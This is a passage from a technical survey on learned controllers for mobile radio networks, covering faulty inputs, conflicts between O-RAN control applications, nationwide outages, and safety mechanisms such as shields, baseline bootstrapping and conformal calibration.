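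The effect of a faulty input depends on how many users share the decision. A false channel report mainly affects the device that sent it, though retransmissions also waste some spectrum. False reports matter more when a controller averages them across a cell. If 5 out of 100 devices report an SINR that is 30 dB too high, the average rises by 1.5 dB, which is more than the usual gap between neighbouring MCS settings. In CellPilot, the threshold controller tested on simulated Brazilian cells, one faulty load counter could affect up to 48 cells because they all use the same thresholds.

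Operators' records contain errors too. The data Liu and colleagues studied was missing some counts of active users from July 2019 to January 2020, and forecasts for part of that period were less accurate. The definitions of some measures also changed over the years, and a model can treat a new definition as a change in users' behaviour.

Wrong data can do lasting damage to a controller that keeps learning. In *Learning During Detection*, one version of the neural receiver trained on its own decoded output, while another trained on pilots, which are known signals sent for reference. When the channel became difficult, a receiver with no further training got 4.5% of bits wrong. Training on decoded output raised this to 11%, while training on pilots kept it below 0.9%. The receiver trained on its own output also recovered slowly once the channel improved. With a strong signal, however, it did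 slightly better than the one trained on pilots, because it had about twelve times as many examples.

The paper attributes the damage to wrong labels, but it also reports that the receiver discarded blocks that failed the integrity check. That should have removed most wrong labels, so the cause is not entirely clear.

The best defence is to rely on what the base station can measure itself. In the uplink, the base station decodes the data, so a device cannot misreport whether a block arrived. In the downlink, the base station can compare channel reports with acknowledgements and discount reports of an excellent channel from a device that fails to decode most of its blocks. Using the median of many reports instead of the average makes a few extreme values almost harmless, and capping how far any one device can move a shared setting limits the remaining harm.

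Checks on a learned model can have the same weakness. According to Huang and colleagues, Release 19 provides three ways to monitor a phone's channel predictions. In two, the phone scores its own predictions and sends only the score or a one-bit warning. If its receiver is faulty, the prediction and the measurement used to check it may be wrong in the same way, and the score will still look good. In the third, the base station calculates the score from more detailed data, but this uses the most radio capacity and is mainly meant for debugging.

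OLLA copes well with a constant error in channel reports, because its offset cancels the error. It is more vulnerable to false acknowledgements. If a faulty phone reports half of its failures as successes, OLLA will hold the reported BLER at 10% while the true figure is 20%. Any learned controller that uses the same acknowledgements has the same problem, although one with more inputs might detect that its other data is inconsistent with them.

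### Users whom the averages hide

A controller trained to maximise total throughput can increase it by taking capacity from users with weak signals. Suppose two users each have half of a 100 MHz channel, one at the cell edge with an SINR of 0 dB and one near the mast with 20 dB. By the formula for maximum spectral efficiency, they could receive at most 50 and 333 Mbit/s. Moving 10 MHz from the first user to the second changes these limits to 40 and 399 Mbit/s. The total rises by 15%, but the user at the cell edge loses 20%.

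Many conventional schedulers use a rule called proportional fairness, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of users' data rates. For two users, this is the same as maximising the product of the rates. In this example the product falls from about 16,600 to 16,000, so a scheduler using this rule would not make the change. A learned scheduler can use the same objective, but its designers have to choose it.

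Error rates can be just as uneven. Wang and colleagues trained a policy for an average BLER of 5%, but users with the strongest signals had the most failures under it. Operators therefore need to check every group of users, not only those at the cell edge. OLLA stayed near 5% at every signal level because it keeps a separate offset for each device.

Older phones may be too rare in the training data to affect the model much. If 3% of phones have an unusual receiver and lose 40% of their blocks, while the rest lose 9%, the average BLER is 9.9%, which appears to meet the 10% target. OLLA would gradually bring each of these phones back to 10%. Errors can also be concentrated in certain places. When forecasts went wrong in early 2022, Liu and colleagues traced most of the largest 5% of errors to suburban base stations, where people moved around differently after the winter break.

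Rules also serve some users badly, so keeping the old rule is not automatically the fairer choice. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, OLLA served slow-moving users about as well as the learned policy, but its average MCS fell to 5.4 at about 60 km/h and 1.9 at about 120 km/h. The learned policy delivered 92% and 75% more data at these speeds, respectively. A single policy on a real road would probably gain less, because the simulated signal was unusually erratic and the researchers trained a separate policy for each speed.

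Emergency calls are so rare that their failure would barely change a reward based on averages. If one connection in 100,000 is an emergency call and half of those calls fail, the overall success rate drops by 0.0005 percentage points. Conventional networks give emergency calls explicit priority. The phone marks the request as an emergency, and the base station can admit it ahead of other traffic. This rule can stay in place alongside a learned controller, but it doesn't help if the controller has switched off the only cell within reach or tilted its antenna away from the caller.

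## Conflicting controllers and faults that spread

Controllers that work well alone can fail together. An operator may buy an energy-saving application from one company and a coverage application from another, and they may never have run together before they start adjusting the same cells. Cells can also fail together because they run the same model or copy the same settings, so one mistake reaches all of them.

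### Three kinds of conflict

The O-RAN Alliance's specifications define three kinds of conflict between control applications, as Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*.

| Kind | What happens | Radio example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two controllers request different values for the same setting | An energy-saving application lowers a cell's transmit power while a coverage application raises it |
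| Indirect | Two controllers change different settings that affect the same result | One controller tilts the antenna and another changes the power, and both move the edge of the cell's coverage |
| Implicit | One controller's action has a side effect on another's goal | An energy-saving application puts a cell to sleep, and its users overload the cells that a load-balancing application is trying to even out |

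Software can catch a direct conflict by comparing requests before they reach the base station. To catch an indirect one, it also needs a list of which settings affect which measurements. In *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) classify a conflict as implicit if the effect is missing from that list. An implicit conflict can therefore become an indirect one once an engineer finds the cause. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) describes the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts as hard to understand. Researchers define the two differently, so their counts of each kind are not comparable.

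### How tilt and power controllers can overcorrect

Suppose the signal at the edge of a cell is 3 dB too weak. A tilt controller raises the beam enough to add 3 dB, and at the same moment a power controller adds 3 dB of transmit power. The signal is now 3 dB too strong. Both controllers measure this and each removes 3 dB, so the signal is 3 dB too weak again. If nothing else changes, the error alternates between −3 and +3 dB forever.

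More generally, if n controllers each correct a share k of the error e they measure, then

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − nk) · eₜ

The error shrinks only if nk is between 0 and 2. The table shows the error in decibels over the first few steps.

| Controllers | Share each corrects | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 50% | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 80% | −3 | +1.8 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
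| Two | 100% | −3 | +3 | −3 | +3 |
| Three | 100% | −3 | +6 | −12 | +24 |

With three controllers, the swings double at every step until a setting reaches its limit. *From 4G to 5G* (2017) warned that the risk of oscillating settings in 4G networks rises with the number of automatic tuning functions.

Neither controller in this example has information about what the other will do next. Faster feedback would not help, because the measurements are already up to date. Users at the cell edge lose coverage in one half of the cycle, and users in neighbouring cells get more interference in the other half. If the neighbours' controllers react to that interference, the swing can spread from cell to cell.

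Engineers can calculate a fix when they know how strongly each controller reacts. *Distributed coordination of self-organizing mechanisms in communication networks* (Tall, Combes and colleagues, 2013) models the controllers with linear equations and looks for a matrix that combines their corrections so that the whole system settles. In the tilt and power example, halving both corrections is enough. The calculation is at best approximate for neural networks, because they do not correct a fixed share of the error. Learning also adds a difficulty that *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* describes as non-stationarity. While one application learns how the network responds to its actions, the other applications keep changing that response.

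### Detecting a conflict in the lab

Applications that run together do not always conflict, so researchers usually set up conflicts on purpose. Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, did this with five commercial phones on an indoor 5G testbed. They divided the cell's spectrum into three slices, or shares reserved for particular services. One application moved spectrum from quiet slices to busy ones, while another guaranteed 40% of the cell to one phone in each slice.

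In a 17-minute run, Sinha and colleagues' detector logged 147 direct, 49 indirect and 11 implicit conflicts. These counts do not indicate how often conflicts would occur in a real network. The direct and indirect conflicts were unavoidable because no slice could receive more than 39% of the cell and the three guarantees added up to 120%. Their counts depended largely on a rule that the detector log the same conflict at most once every 20 seconds. The researchers used their own definition of an implicit conflict, which was a slice's share changing at least four times within a set period.

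Conflicting commands may also have little effect on the radio. In the first 150 control cycles, slices exceeded their configured maximums 39% of the time, because the base station's software treated each maximum as a weight rather than a firm limit.

Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, also found that a large difference in settings can produce a much smaller difference in service. They used a radio emulator with one base station and three devices. One application cut each slice's spectrum to save energy, and the other increased it to raise throughput. When each ran alone, the two chose almost entirely different amounts of spectrum. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of their choices was 0.99, where 1 means no overlap. For throughput, the gap was only 0.34, probably because each device needed at most 2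 Mbit/s and often had enough spectrum either way.

The study also shows that timing matters, because the base station follows whichever command arrived last. Two applications that act equally often can make a setting oscillate, but if one acts much more often, its choice is in force most of the time. Brach del Prever and colleagues predict the result of running both by weighting each application's usual behaviour by how often it acts. If one acts every 2 seconds and the other every 10, the weights are 5/6 and 1/6. The predictions closely matched the measured throughput in all three timing combinations tested. But the method assumes that neither application changes its behaviour in response to the other, and in the tilt and power example both do.

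### Four remedies

The table applies the main remedies to the cell whose signal is 3 dB too weak.

| Remedy | What happens to the 3 dB error | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | The power controller corrects it, and the system rejects the tilt change | Somebody must first have recorded that tilt and power affect the same result |
| Coordinator | A third program chooses one change or a mixture | The coordinator's own prediction may be wrong |
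| Joint training | The two controllers learn to share the correction | Replacing either one may require training both again |
| Limits on how often a setting may change | Power settles within minutes, and the tilt controller, which acts once a day, finds no error left | If both have the same limit and act together, they still overcorrect, only more slowly |

Fixed priority has the most direct experimental support. Sultana and colleagues tested it over the air with three phones and two slices. One application favoured the first slice, and the other split the spectrum evenly. With one phone in each slice, both applications produced an even split. When a third phone joined the first slice, the first application gave that slice about 58% of the spectrum, while the second still gave it 50%. Each application sent its own values every ten seconds.

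The researchers ran the test ten times without conflict control and ten times with a rule that always rejected the second application's request. The rule cut the average standard deviation of a phone's throughput by 78%, from 2.96 to 0.65 Mbit/s. Average throughput was 6% higher with the rule, but it varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. In one run without the rule, a phone's throughput swung between about 10 and 24 Mbit/s, far more than a shift of eight percentage points in spectrum would explain, so the repeated reconfiguration may have disrupted the connection. The test supports using the rule, but it doesn't show how learned controllers would behave under it, because both applications followed fixed formulas.

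Under fixed priority, the lower-priority application achieves nothing whenever two applications disagree. For example, an energy saver that always loses to a coverage application saves little energy.

### Coordinators that decide case by case

The coordinator that Wadud and colleagues tested in simulation tries to step in only when a conflict threatens coverage. A coverage application and an energy-saving application send opposite requests for a cell's power. Every half second, the coordinator takes these steps:

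1. It adds the requested power changes to the weakest signal in the cell, which gives a prediction for the next cycle.
2. It puts a margin of 3.36 dB on either side. About 95% of past prediction errors were smaller than this.
3. If the whole range is above the operator's limit of −95 dBm, it lets both requests through.
4. If the whole range is below the limit, it blocks or shrinks the power cut.
5. If the range includes the limit, it holds back the power cut and waits for the next measurement. After two such delays, it treats the conflict as in step 4.

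For example, requests of +1 and −1 dB cancel out, so the predicted signal equals the current one. If that signal is −90 dBm, the coordinator allows both requests. At −95 dBm it waits, and at −102 dBm it blocks the −1 dB request. The simulation had 13 base stations and 117 devices, and the figures are averages over 20 runs.

| Policy | Throughput | Energy used by the radios | Weakest signal below the limit |
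|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict control | 68.4 Mbit/s | 4,513 J | 92.8% of decisions |
| Coverage application always wins | 76.8 Mbit/s | 4,426 J | 78.5% |
| Case-by-case coordinator | 80.2 Mbit/s | 4,396 J | 58.2% |

The coordinator did best on all three measures, but coverage was still too weak at more than half of its decisions. The paper's statistical safety guarantee applies only to the conflicts that the coordinator lets through, which were about 5% of the total. None of these led to a signal below the limit.

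The abstract also reports 30% fewer unnecessary interventions than with fixed priority. In the run behind that figure, the coordinator fully intervened in 280 of 400 conflicts and held back requests in another 101, so it altered or delayed 381 in total, only 5% fewer than fixed priority did. It is also unclear why the coordinator left fewer weak signals than a rule that always favours coverage, since it usually made the same kind of change as that rule and used slightly less energy.

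In an earlier paper, *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) tried to weigh the benefit of each intervention against its cost. They simulated four applications, including a mobility controller trained with RL, and saw about 118 conflicts per run. The coordinator stepped in about 23 times, and its average score per intervention was 3.9 times that of a policy of always stepping in. That comparison favours a selective policy because it ignores the conflicts left alone. Averaged over all conflicts, the coordinator scored 0.027, while always stepping in scored 0.034. A simpler rule, which stepped in whenever the estimated benefit exceeded the estimated cost, scored 0.047.

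A more elaborate coordinator tests each option on a digital twin, a simulation meant to match the live network. In *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the twin is wrong. In their simulation of seven cells, an energy-saving application requested a transmit power of 10 dBm for the central cell, and a coverage application requested 46 dBm. The coordinator tried 21 mixtures of the two settings on the twin and applied the best one.

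This worked perfectly with an accurate twin, but total throughput fell to about 53 Mbit/s when the twin's value for the neighbouring cells' power was wrong by 10 dB. A second version continually compared the twin's predictions with live results and returned to the best setting already shown to work if the average error grew too large. With the same 10 dB error, this version kept throughput at about 64 Mbit/s.

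The test conditions favored this fallback. The twin was accurate for the first ten steps, so the coordinator had time to find a good setting, and the live network's conditions then stayed the same. If traffic had moved elsewhere, the remembered setting might have become a bad one. The researchers also chose the switching threshold by comparing results on the evaluation runs, which probably makes the final figures look somewhat too good.

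### Training together or taking turns

Controllers that are trained jointly don't need a separate system to settle conflicts between them. *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mobile Networks* (2021) treats base stations as nodes in a graph and learns a value for each connected pair, so that the choice of antenna tilt accounts for its effect on neighboring stations. All pairs share one neural network, so data from each pair helps train the others. The method worked with more than 200 agents on a tilt problem and outperformed other multi-agent training methods.

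Training agents to coordinate suits a single developer who controls all of them. Competing companies would have to share models or train them in a common simulator, and an update to one product could disrupt the learned coordination. Cinemre (2025) therefore proposes a scheduler that decides when each existing application may run, without retraining any of them.

Limits on how often settings may change are simple and need no access to the models. They work best when the controllers have clearly different speeds, so that the faster one finishes adjusting before the slower one measures. Limiting the size of each change helps less. If the tilt and power controllers may each move the signal by at most 1 dB at a time, the error goes from −3 to −1 dB and then alternates between +1 and −1 dB. To stop this alternation, the controllers must also ignore errors of 1 dB or less. These limits are a drawback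 in an emergency, since a controller that may act only once a day cannot restore coverage quickly when a neighbouring cell fails.

### One model in a thousand cells

Using the same model in every cell can make failures less frequent but more widespread. Suppose each of 1,000 cells has its own controller, and each controller has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. About ten cells fail per day, usually in different places, and neighbouring cells can take over many of their users. Now suppose all 1,000 cells share one model, with a 1% chance per day that something triggers a fault in it everywhere. The average is still ten failed cells per day, but no cells fail on 99 days out of 100, and on the other day they all fail, leaving no working neighbours to take over their users.

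A month-long trial of the shared model would have about a 74% chance of passing without a failure, even if it covered every cell. Adding cells to a trial therefore gives little protection against a fault triggered by a rare event that affects them all, such as a software update or a public holiday.

A shared template of settings can also be wrong for some sites from the start. Prasad and colleagues applied identical settings to stationary and fast-moving devices on their private 5G network. Throughput was steady for the stationary devices but lower and erratic for the moving ones, and changing the settings raised the moving devices' throughput more than fivefold. They also describe older tools that recommend the value most common among similar cells, assuming that widely used settings are good. If the most common value is bad, these tools copy it to the remaining cells, and the larger majority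 makes it look even safer.

Software can distribute a template within minutes, but the effect of a new antenna tilt may take days to show. By the time engineers notice a problem in the first cells, every other cell may already have the same setting.

### Two nationwide outages

Conventional configuration errors show how far a single change can reach. Learned radio controllers did not cause either of the outages below.

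At 2:42 a.m. on 22 February 2024, the American operator AT&T made a network change that contained an equipment configuration error. A nationwide outage began three minutes later, according to the *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* from the FCC, the US communications regulator. The error made the network enter a "protect mode" intended to contain the damage, and AT&T's customers lost all voice and 5G data service.

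The outage lasted at least 12 hours and affected more than 125 million devices in all 50 states, according to the Benton Institute's summary of the report (2024). It blocked more than 92 million voice calls and more than 25,000 calls to emergency call centres. Police, firefighters and other users of FirstNet, the public-safety network that AT&T runs, also lost service.

AT&T had put the misconfigured equipment into the network without a proper review, according to Urgent Communications' *FCC report outlines cause of AT&T’s February outage, impact on FirstNet*. Tech.co's *The Real Reason Behind the AT&T Outage That Blocked 92M Calls* reports the FCC's conclusion that the company had either not imitated the live network well enough in its tests or not tested the effect on the wider network. AT&T also skipped a test after installation that could have revealed the faulty equipment sooner. A learned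 controller that passes its tests in one cell could cause trouble in the same way if nobody has tested how the rest of the network reacts to it.

The Canadian operator Rogers had a similar failure on 8 July 2022. During an upgrade of its core network, engineers removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached the central routers. The extra information overwhelmed the routers, and more than 12 million customers lost service, many for about a day. The base stations kept transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to Rogers and did not switch to another operator's network for emergency calls. Those base stations would have looked healthy from radio measurements alone.

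### What operators have to disclose

Both outages became public because millions of people noticed them and regulators investigated. Smaller failures get much less attention. American operators must report large outages to the FCC, which normally keeps the reports confidential. The reporting requirement depends on how many users lose service and for how long, regardless of what kind of software chose the settings.

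A learned controller that cuts speeds by 30% in a few hundred cells would probably not cause a reportable outage, because phones there could still connect. The operator could switch the controller off without telling anyone outside the company but its supplier. Users would be unlikely to identify the cause, since a poor MCS choice and a busy cell both look like a slow connection. A lack of public incidents would therefore be weak evidence that learned controllers are reliable.

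## Limiting what a learned controller may do

Before switching on a controller, an operator has to limit the harm it could do, because small failures rarely become public. The table lists the main protections, from simplest to most complex.

| Protection | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on a setting | The setting stays in its range and changes by at most one step at a time | Every value in the range is acceptable |
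| Safety shield: a program checks each proposed action | No action that the program recognises as unsafe reaches the network | The program's rules and measurements are right, and a safe alternative exists |
| Baseline bootstrapping: the new policy copies the old one where data is scarce | The new policy very probably does about as well as the old one, or better | The logs describe the network that the policy will control |
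| Constrained RL: training limits a cost | At best, an average cost below the limit | Training has finished, and its simulator or data match the network |
| Statistical calibration: past errors determine a safety margin | A chosen failure rate, on average | Future data resemble the calibration data |

### Limits on range and step size

Hard limits need only a few lines of ordinary code between the controller and the base station. In *An LLM-Driven Traffic-Control xApp for Dynamic 5G RAN Intents*, this code first discards any operation not on a list of permitted ones. It then forces each number into a range, such as 5 to 100 milliseconds for the target queueing delay. If the configuration is still invalid, the code installs a default one.

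*Agentic Open RAN* (2026) adds time-based limits. A tuning program proposes small changes every 30 to 60 seconds, and each parameter has a permitted range, a maximum step and a waiting period between changes. A change can also expire, which restores the old value even if nobody has noticed a problem. The tuning program cannot alter the hard limits.

*From Intents to Actions* (2026) also caps the total number of changes and reports the percentage of updates that the limits cut off. An operator who sees a high percentage can tell that the controller spends much of its time at the edge of the permitted range, where a fixed setting would do the same job.

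Hard limits work whatever the model has learned, but a range wide enough to be useful usually includes bad values. In the tilt simulations described below, the antennas are 32 metres high and the downtilt can range from 1° to 16°. On flat ground, the centre of the beam would land about 1,830 metres away at 1° and 112 metres away at 16°, and few cells need either setting. A step limit gives engineers time to react to a series of changes but doesn't prevent it. At 1° a day, a controller can still move from 6° to 12° in six days.

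Separate limits on each setting also miss harmful combinations, such as two neighbouring antennas that both tilt down and leave a gap in coverage between them. *xTRUCE* (2026), a program that settles conflicts between xApps, therefore checks the whole action against physical limits, such as total transmit power, and the operator's rules, such as a guaranteed data rate for protected users. It uses the xApps' preferences only to choose between actions that pass both checks. If it finds nothing better in time, it uses a simple action that also passes. This assumes such an action always exists, but in an overloaded cell the guaranteed rates might need more power than the physical limit allows.

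Engineers can also find the safe range by measurement. *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) does this on a 5G testbed whose base stations run partly on shared cloud servers. A setting, such as an allocation of processor time, counts as safe if the network meets its requirements with at least a chosen probability. The method first combines measurements of the running network with a map of 367 cause-and-effect links between 220 variables. It then widens the estimated safe range through small experiments, choosing those that most reduce its uncertainty.

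Hammar and colleagues prove that the resulting range is safe with a specified probability, under statistical assumptions about how performance varies with the settings. Their method needed up to ten times less data than methods without the map, but it depends on the map being correct. The experiments also carry some risk, because they use settings that nobody has tried before.

### A shield between the controller and the network

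A hard limit cannot tell whether 6° is a good tilt for a particular cell today. A safety shield tries to judge each action in its current conditions. Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues (2020), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation*, described an early version at Ericsson:

1. One or more RL agents propose tilting a cell's antenna up a step, down a step or not at all.
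2. Trusted baselines, such as the operator's existing rule, make their own proposals.
3. The shield selects one proposal and applies it.
4. The shield sends the result to the agents and baselines, along with the action it applied.

Step 4 prevents a learning error. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful tilt, the shield keeps the current tilt instead, and coverage stays good. If the agent credits its own proposal for the good coverage, it learns that the harmful tilt works. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends logging both the proposed and the executed action, and learning only from the consequences of the executed one.

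Aumayr and colleagues define safety as doing at least as well as a baseline that operators already accept. They tried two ways for the shield to select an action. In one, a neural network predicts the coverage, capacity and interference that each proposed action would produce, and the shield applies the action with the best prediction. In the other, the shield applies a baseline's action with probability k and the agent's action otherwise. The value of k starts close to 1 and falls by 0.1 whenever the average reward over the last two training episodes is at least as high as over the previous two.

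In a simulated city with 21 cells and 2,000 users, an agent without a shield began with much worse coverage than the existing rule. With either kind of shield, it stayed close to the rule from the start, and with the predictor it soon did slightly better.

The method based on k does not check individual actions, so at k = 0.9, one action in ten comes unchecked from an agent that has barely started learning. Because k can only fall, the agent eventually has full control, and the old rule does not return if the network changes later.

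The predictor examines each action, but it is also a learned model and becomes less accurate on unfamiliar data. In the reported tests, its training data came from the simulator used for testing. Aumayr and colleagues found that a predictor trained on a real network's history did about as well, but they did not test the shield on a live network.

Later shields use more explicit checks. In *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control* (2021), an engineer writes the requirement in a formal logic. Software then builds a simplified model of the network from logged data and blocks actions that would break the requirement in that model. If it finds no safe sequence of actions, the next step is to change or relax the requirement. The protection therefore depends on how accurate the model is, and the shield may enforce a weaker requirement than the engineer first wrote.

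*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that combines written rules with a small neural network. The rules correct simple violations, for example by scaling down resource shares that add up to more than 100%. The network then estimates the risk to service. If the risk is too high, the shield reuses an action that kept service within tolerated bounds in the most similar past conditions.

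### A shielded controller that loses to a fixed rule

Even if a shield stops every prohibited action, the controller may not be worth installing. In *FAROS*, Eftekhari, Mortazavi and colleagues (2026) simulated a controller that adjusts the resources of three groups of traffic. At each step it can raise or lower a group's resources by 10%, switch the scheduling method, do both, or do nothing. The shield removes prohibited actions, scores the rest, and replaces the controller's choice if another is clearly better.

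Across 150,000 decisions, the checker changed 22.6% of the proposals. Prohibited actions in risky conditions fell from 16.8% of proposals to zero. The table compares the controller with a simpler shield and a fixed rule that involves no learning.

| Controller | Average reward | Service recovered within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with a simple shield | 0.246 | 80.9% |
| Learned, with the full checker | 0.278 | 90.6% |
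| Fixed rule | 0.302 | 97.6% |

Both shields blocked every prohibited action, but service still failed to recover in 9–19% of cases. "Prohibited" covers only what the written rules describe.

The fixed rule had an advantage because it matched the simulator's formulas. But the checker also used those formulas to score actions, so the test did not show how well the checker would work when its predictions were wrong. The simulator also let each group of traffic take more resources without taking them from the others, which is impossible in a full cell. Eftekhari and colleagues do not claim that their controller is better than the rule. An operator considering any shielded controller should ask how it compares with its fallback running alone.

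### Copying the old policy when data is scarce

A shield acts while the controller runs, whereas baseline bootstrapping limits the policy during offline RL, which trains it from logs. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduced the method. Engineers choose a minimum number of examples, N. If the log contains fewer than N examples of an action in a given state, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the old policy. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least N examples.

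Suppose a cell has weak coverage at its edge. In this state, the old policy keeps the tilt 90% of the time and raises the beam 10% of the time. Engineers set N to 20.

| Times the state occurs in the log | Keep the tilt | Raise the beam | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 examples, average reward 0.5 | 10 examples, average reward 0.8 | Keep 90%, raise 10%, as before |
| 300 | 270 examples, average reward 0.5 | 30 examples, average reward 0.8 | Always raise |

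The method does not use ten good results, because they could be luck. Thirty are less likely to be luck but still could be, so the method guarantees only that, with high confidence, the new policy will approximately match or beat the old one.

If the old policy had never raised the beam in this state, the new one never would either, however long the log.

In *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues applied the method at Ericsson to antenna tilt in a simulated network with 21 cells. They trained a policy on 100 records from an operator's existing rule. In the table, higher (less negative) scores are better.

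| Policy | Average | Worst 5% of runs | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rule | −0.219 | −0.309 | −0.626 |
| New policy, trained on the rule's log | −0.151 | −0.224 | −0.295 |
| Best policy found | −0.141 | −0.211 | −0.295 |

The new policy closed (0.219 − 0.151)/(0.219 − 0.141), or about 87%, of the gap between the rule and the best policy. It also helped the worst cell, which an average would not have shown. (The paper prints the new policy's worst-cell score without a minus sign, evidently by mistake, since every other score is negative.)

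However, the method's guarantee does not clearly apply to this result. The results table gives N as 100, equal to the number of records, though the text gives 10 for the best configuration. With N at 100, almost every action would count as rare. A policy that copied the rule in all those cases would have scored the same as the rule.

This is probably because the copying affects only the value estimates during training. According to the paper, the finished policy picks actions at random, favouring those with higher estimates, whether or not the log contains enough examples of them.

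The study's way of counting examples is also doubtful. Coverage and capacity vary continuously, so the same state rarely occurs twice, and Vannella and colleagues replace the count with a sum of distances between states. As printed, the formula gives examples from very different states more weight than examples from similar ones, which is the opposite of what the method needs. Vannella and colleagues also found that results depended heavily on N, especially for the worst cell when the rule had generated the log.

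Two improved versions of the method already existed. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one, so the new policy can move further from the old one as the evidence grows. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates the old policy from the log, which would help an operator whose supplier does not disclose that policy.

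More recent work on Open RAN has mostly used other methods. Among the examples in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, SafeSlice uses a learned cost model to change a proposed division of resources into one the model predicts is safe. 2OffRAN trains a handover controller on logged data and also uses logged data to estimate the controller's performance before deployment.

### Why a limit on the average allows rare disasters

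Constrained RL gives the controller a cost to limit as well as a reward to maximise. If R is the total reward in an episode, C is the total cost (such as seconds without coverage) and d is the limit, training looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E is the average over episodes. A common method adjusts the penalty on the cost during training, as Wang and colleagues did for their target BLER. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, such methods typically meet their limits only on average, and most reliably near the end of training. A controller that is still learning on a live network therefore needs other protection.

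A limit on an average can also allow a serious failure. If a cell is allowed to be out of service for 1% of the year, it can fail for three and a half days in a row and stay within the limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well below a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit.

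A stricter measure is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, which is 100 in this example. Tetteh and Fleming measured it for five standard algorithms on simulated robot navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, and found values between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on their average cost over all episodes. The one that met it had an average cost of 19 overall but 139 in its worst 10% of episodes, and its reward was about a ninth of the best policies' reward.

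Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of constraint on navigation. The reward fell almost to zero before the worst episodes came within the limit. On simulated running tasks with a speed limit, however, several methods kept the worst episodes within the limit and still earned a high reward. They suggest this is possible when a policy can often be safe and productive in the same episode.

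None of these tasks involved radio, but cells probably differ in a similar way. A cell with spare capacity can meet its service guarantees without giving up much throughput, while a permanently crowded one may not be able to.

### Turning past errors into a safety margin

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a margin with a known failure rate. Suppose a model predicts SINR, and engineers want the true value to be at least as high as the prediction 90% of the time. They take 99 predictions on data not used in training, calculate how much each one overestimated the SINR, and sort the errors. With n examples and a permitted failure rate α, the margin is the error at position

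(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so they use the 90th smallest error. If that error is 3 dB, they subtract 3 dB from every new prediction.

The method works with any model, however inaccurate. As Simeone, Park and Zecchin (2025) explain in *Conformal Calibration*, it assumes only that old and new data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. But a poor model needs a wide margin, which reduces the data rate. At a predicted SINR of 10 dB, a margin of 3 dB lowers the theoretical maximum rate by about 25%.

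A better description of the uncertainty can reduce the performance lost to caution. Simeone and colleagues describe a device that must limit its power to avoid disturbing a licensed receiver. The channel between the two may stay steady or suddenly drop. A single range of predicted channel values has to include everything between those two outcomes, which two narrow ranges can leave out. With the same prediction model, the narrow ranges let the device transmit at higher power.

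Goel and Chepuri (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Multiuser Beamforming*, calibrate the final decision instead of the prediction. In their simulation, a base station with eight antennas serves three users, and signals from other devices corrupt 4% of its channel estimates. The base station aims for a higher signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR) than each user needs, using 3,000 past examples to set the margin. It transmits only if the required power is within its budget. The goal was to keep the share of cases in which it fails any user at or below 1%.

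| Method | Transmits | Transmits but fails a user |
|---|---|---|
| Margin based on past failures | 99.98% | 0.98% |
| Margin that assumes only ordinary noise | 100% | 10.10% |
| Protection against every plausible channel | 0.19% | 0% |

The last method met the target by almost never transmitting, so a failure rate means little unless the researchers also report how often the system provides service. The successful method used about 3 dB more power (roughly double) than the one that assumes ordinary noise. Goel and Chepuri recalibrated it for each level of corruption they tested, so their results don't show what happens if corruption becomes more common after calibration.

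Sometimes limited resources determine how many options a controller can consider. For example, a base station may have time to test only four beams. In *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use calibration data to estimate how often such a limited set leaves out the right answer. The operator can't choose the failure rate but has a reliable estimate of it.

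### When the future differs from the calibration data

Sharma, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Risk-Controlled Throughput Forecasting Actually Control Risk?*, tested a published calibration method on measurements from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The method produces a cautious throughput forecast that should be too high at most 35% of the time. It stayed within this limit at all three locations when they split the data at random into calibration and test sets, but at only one when they calibrated on earlier data and tested on later data.

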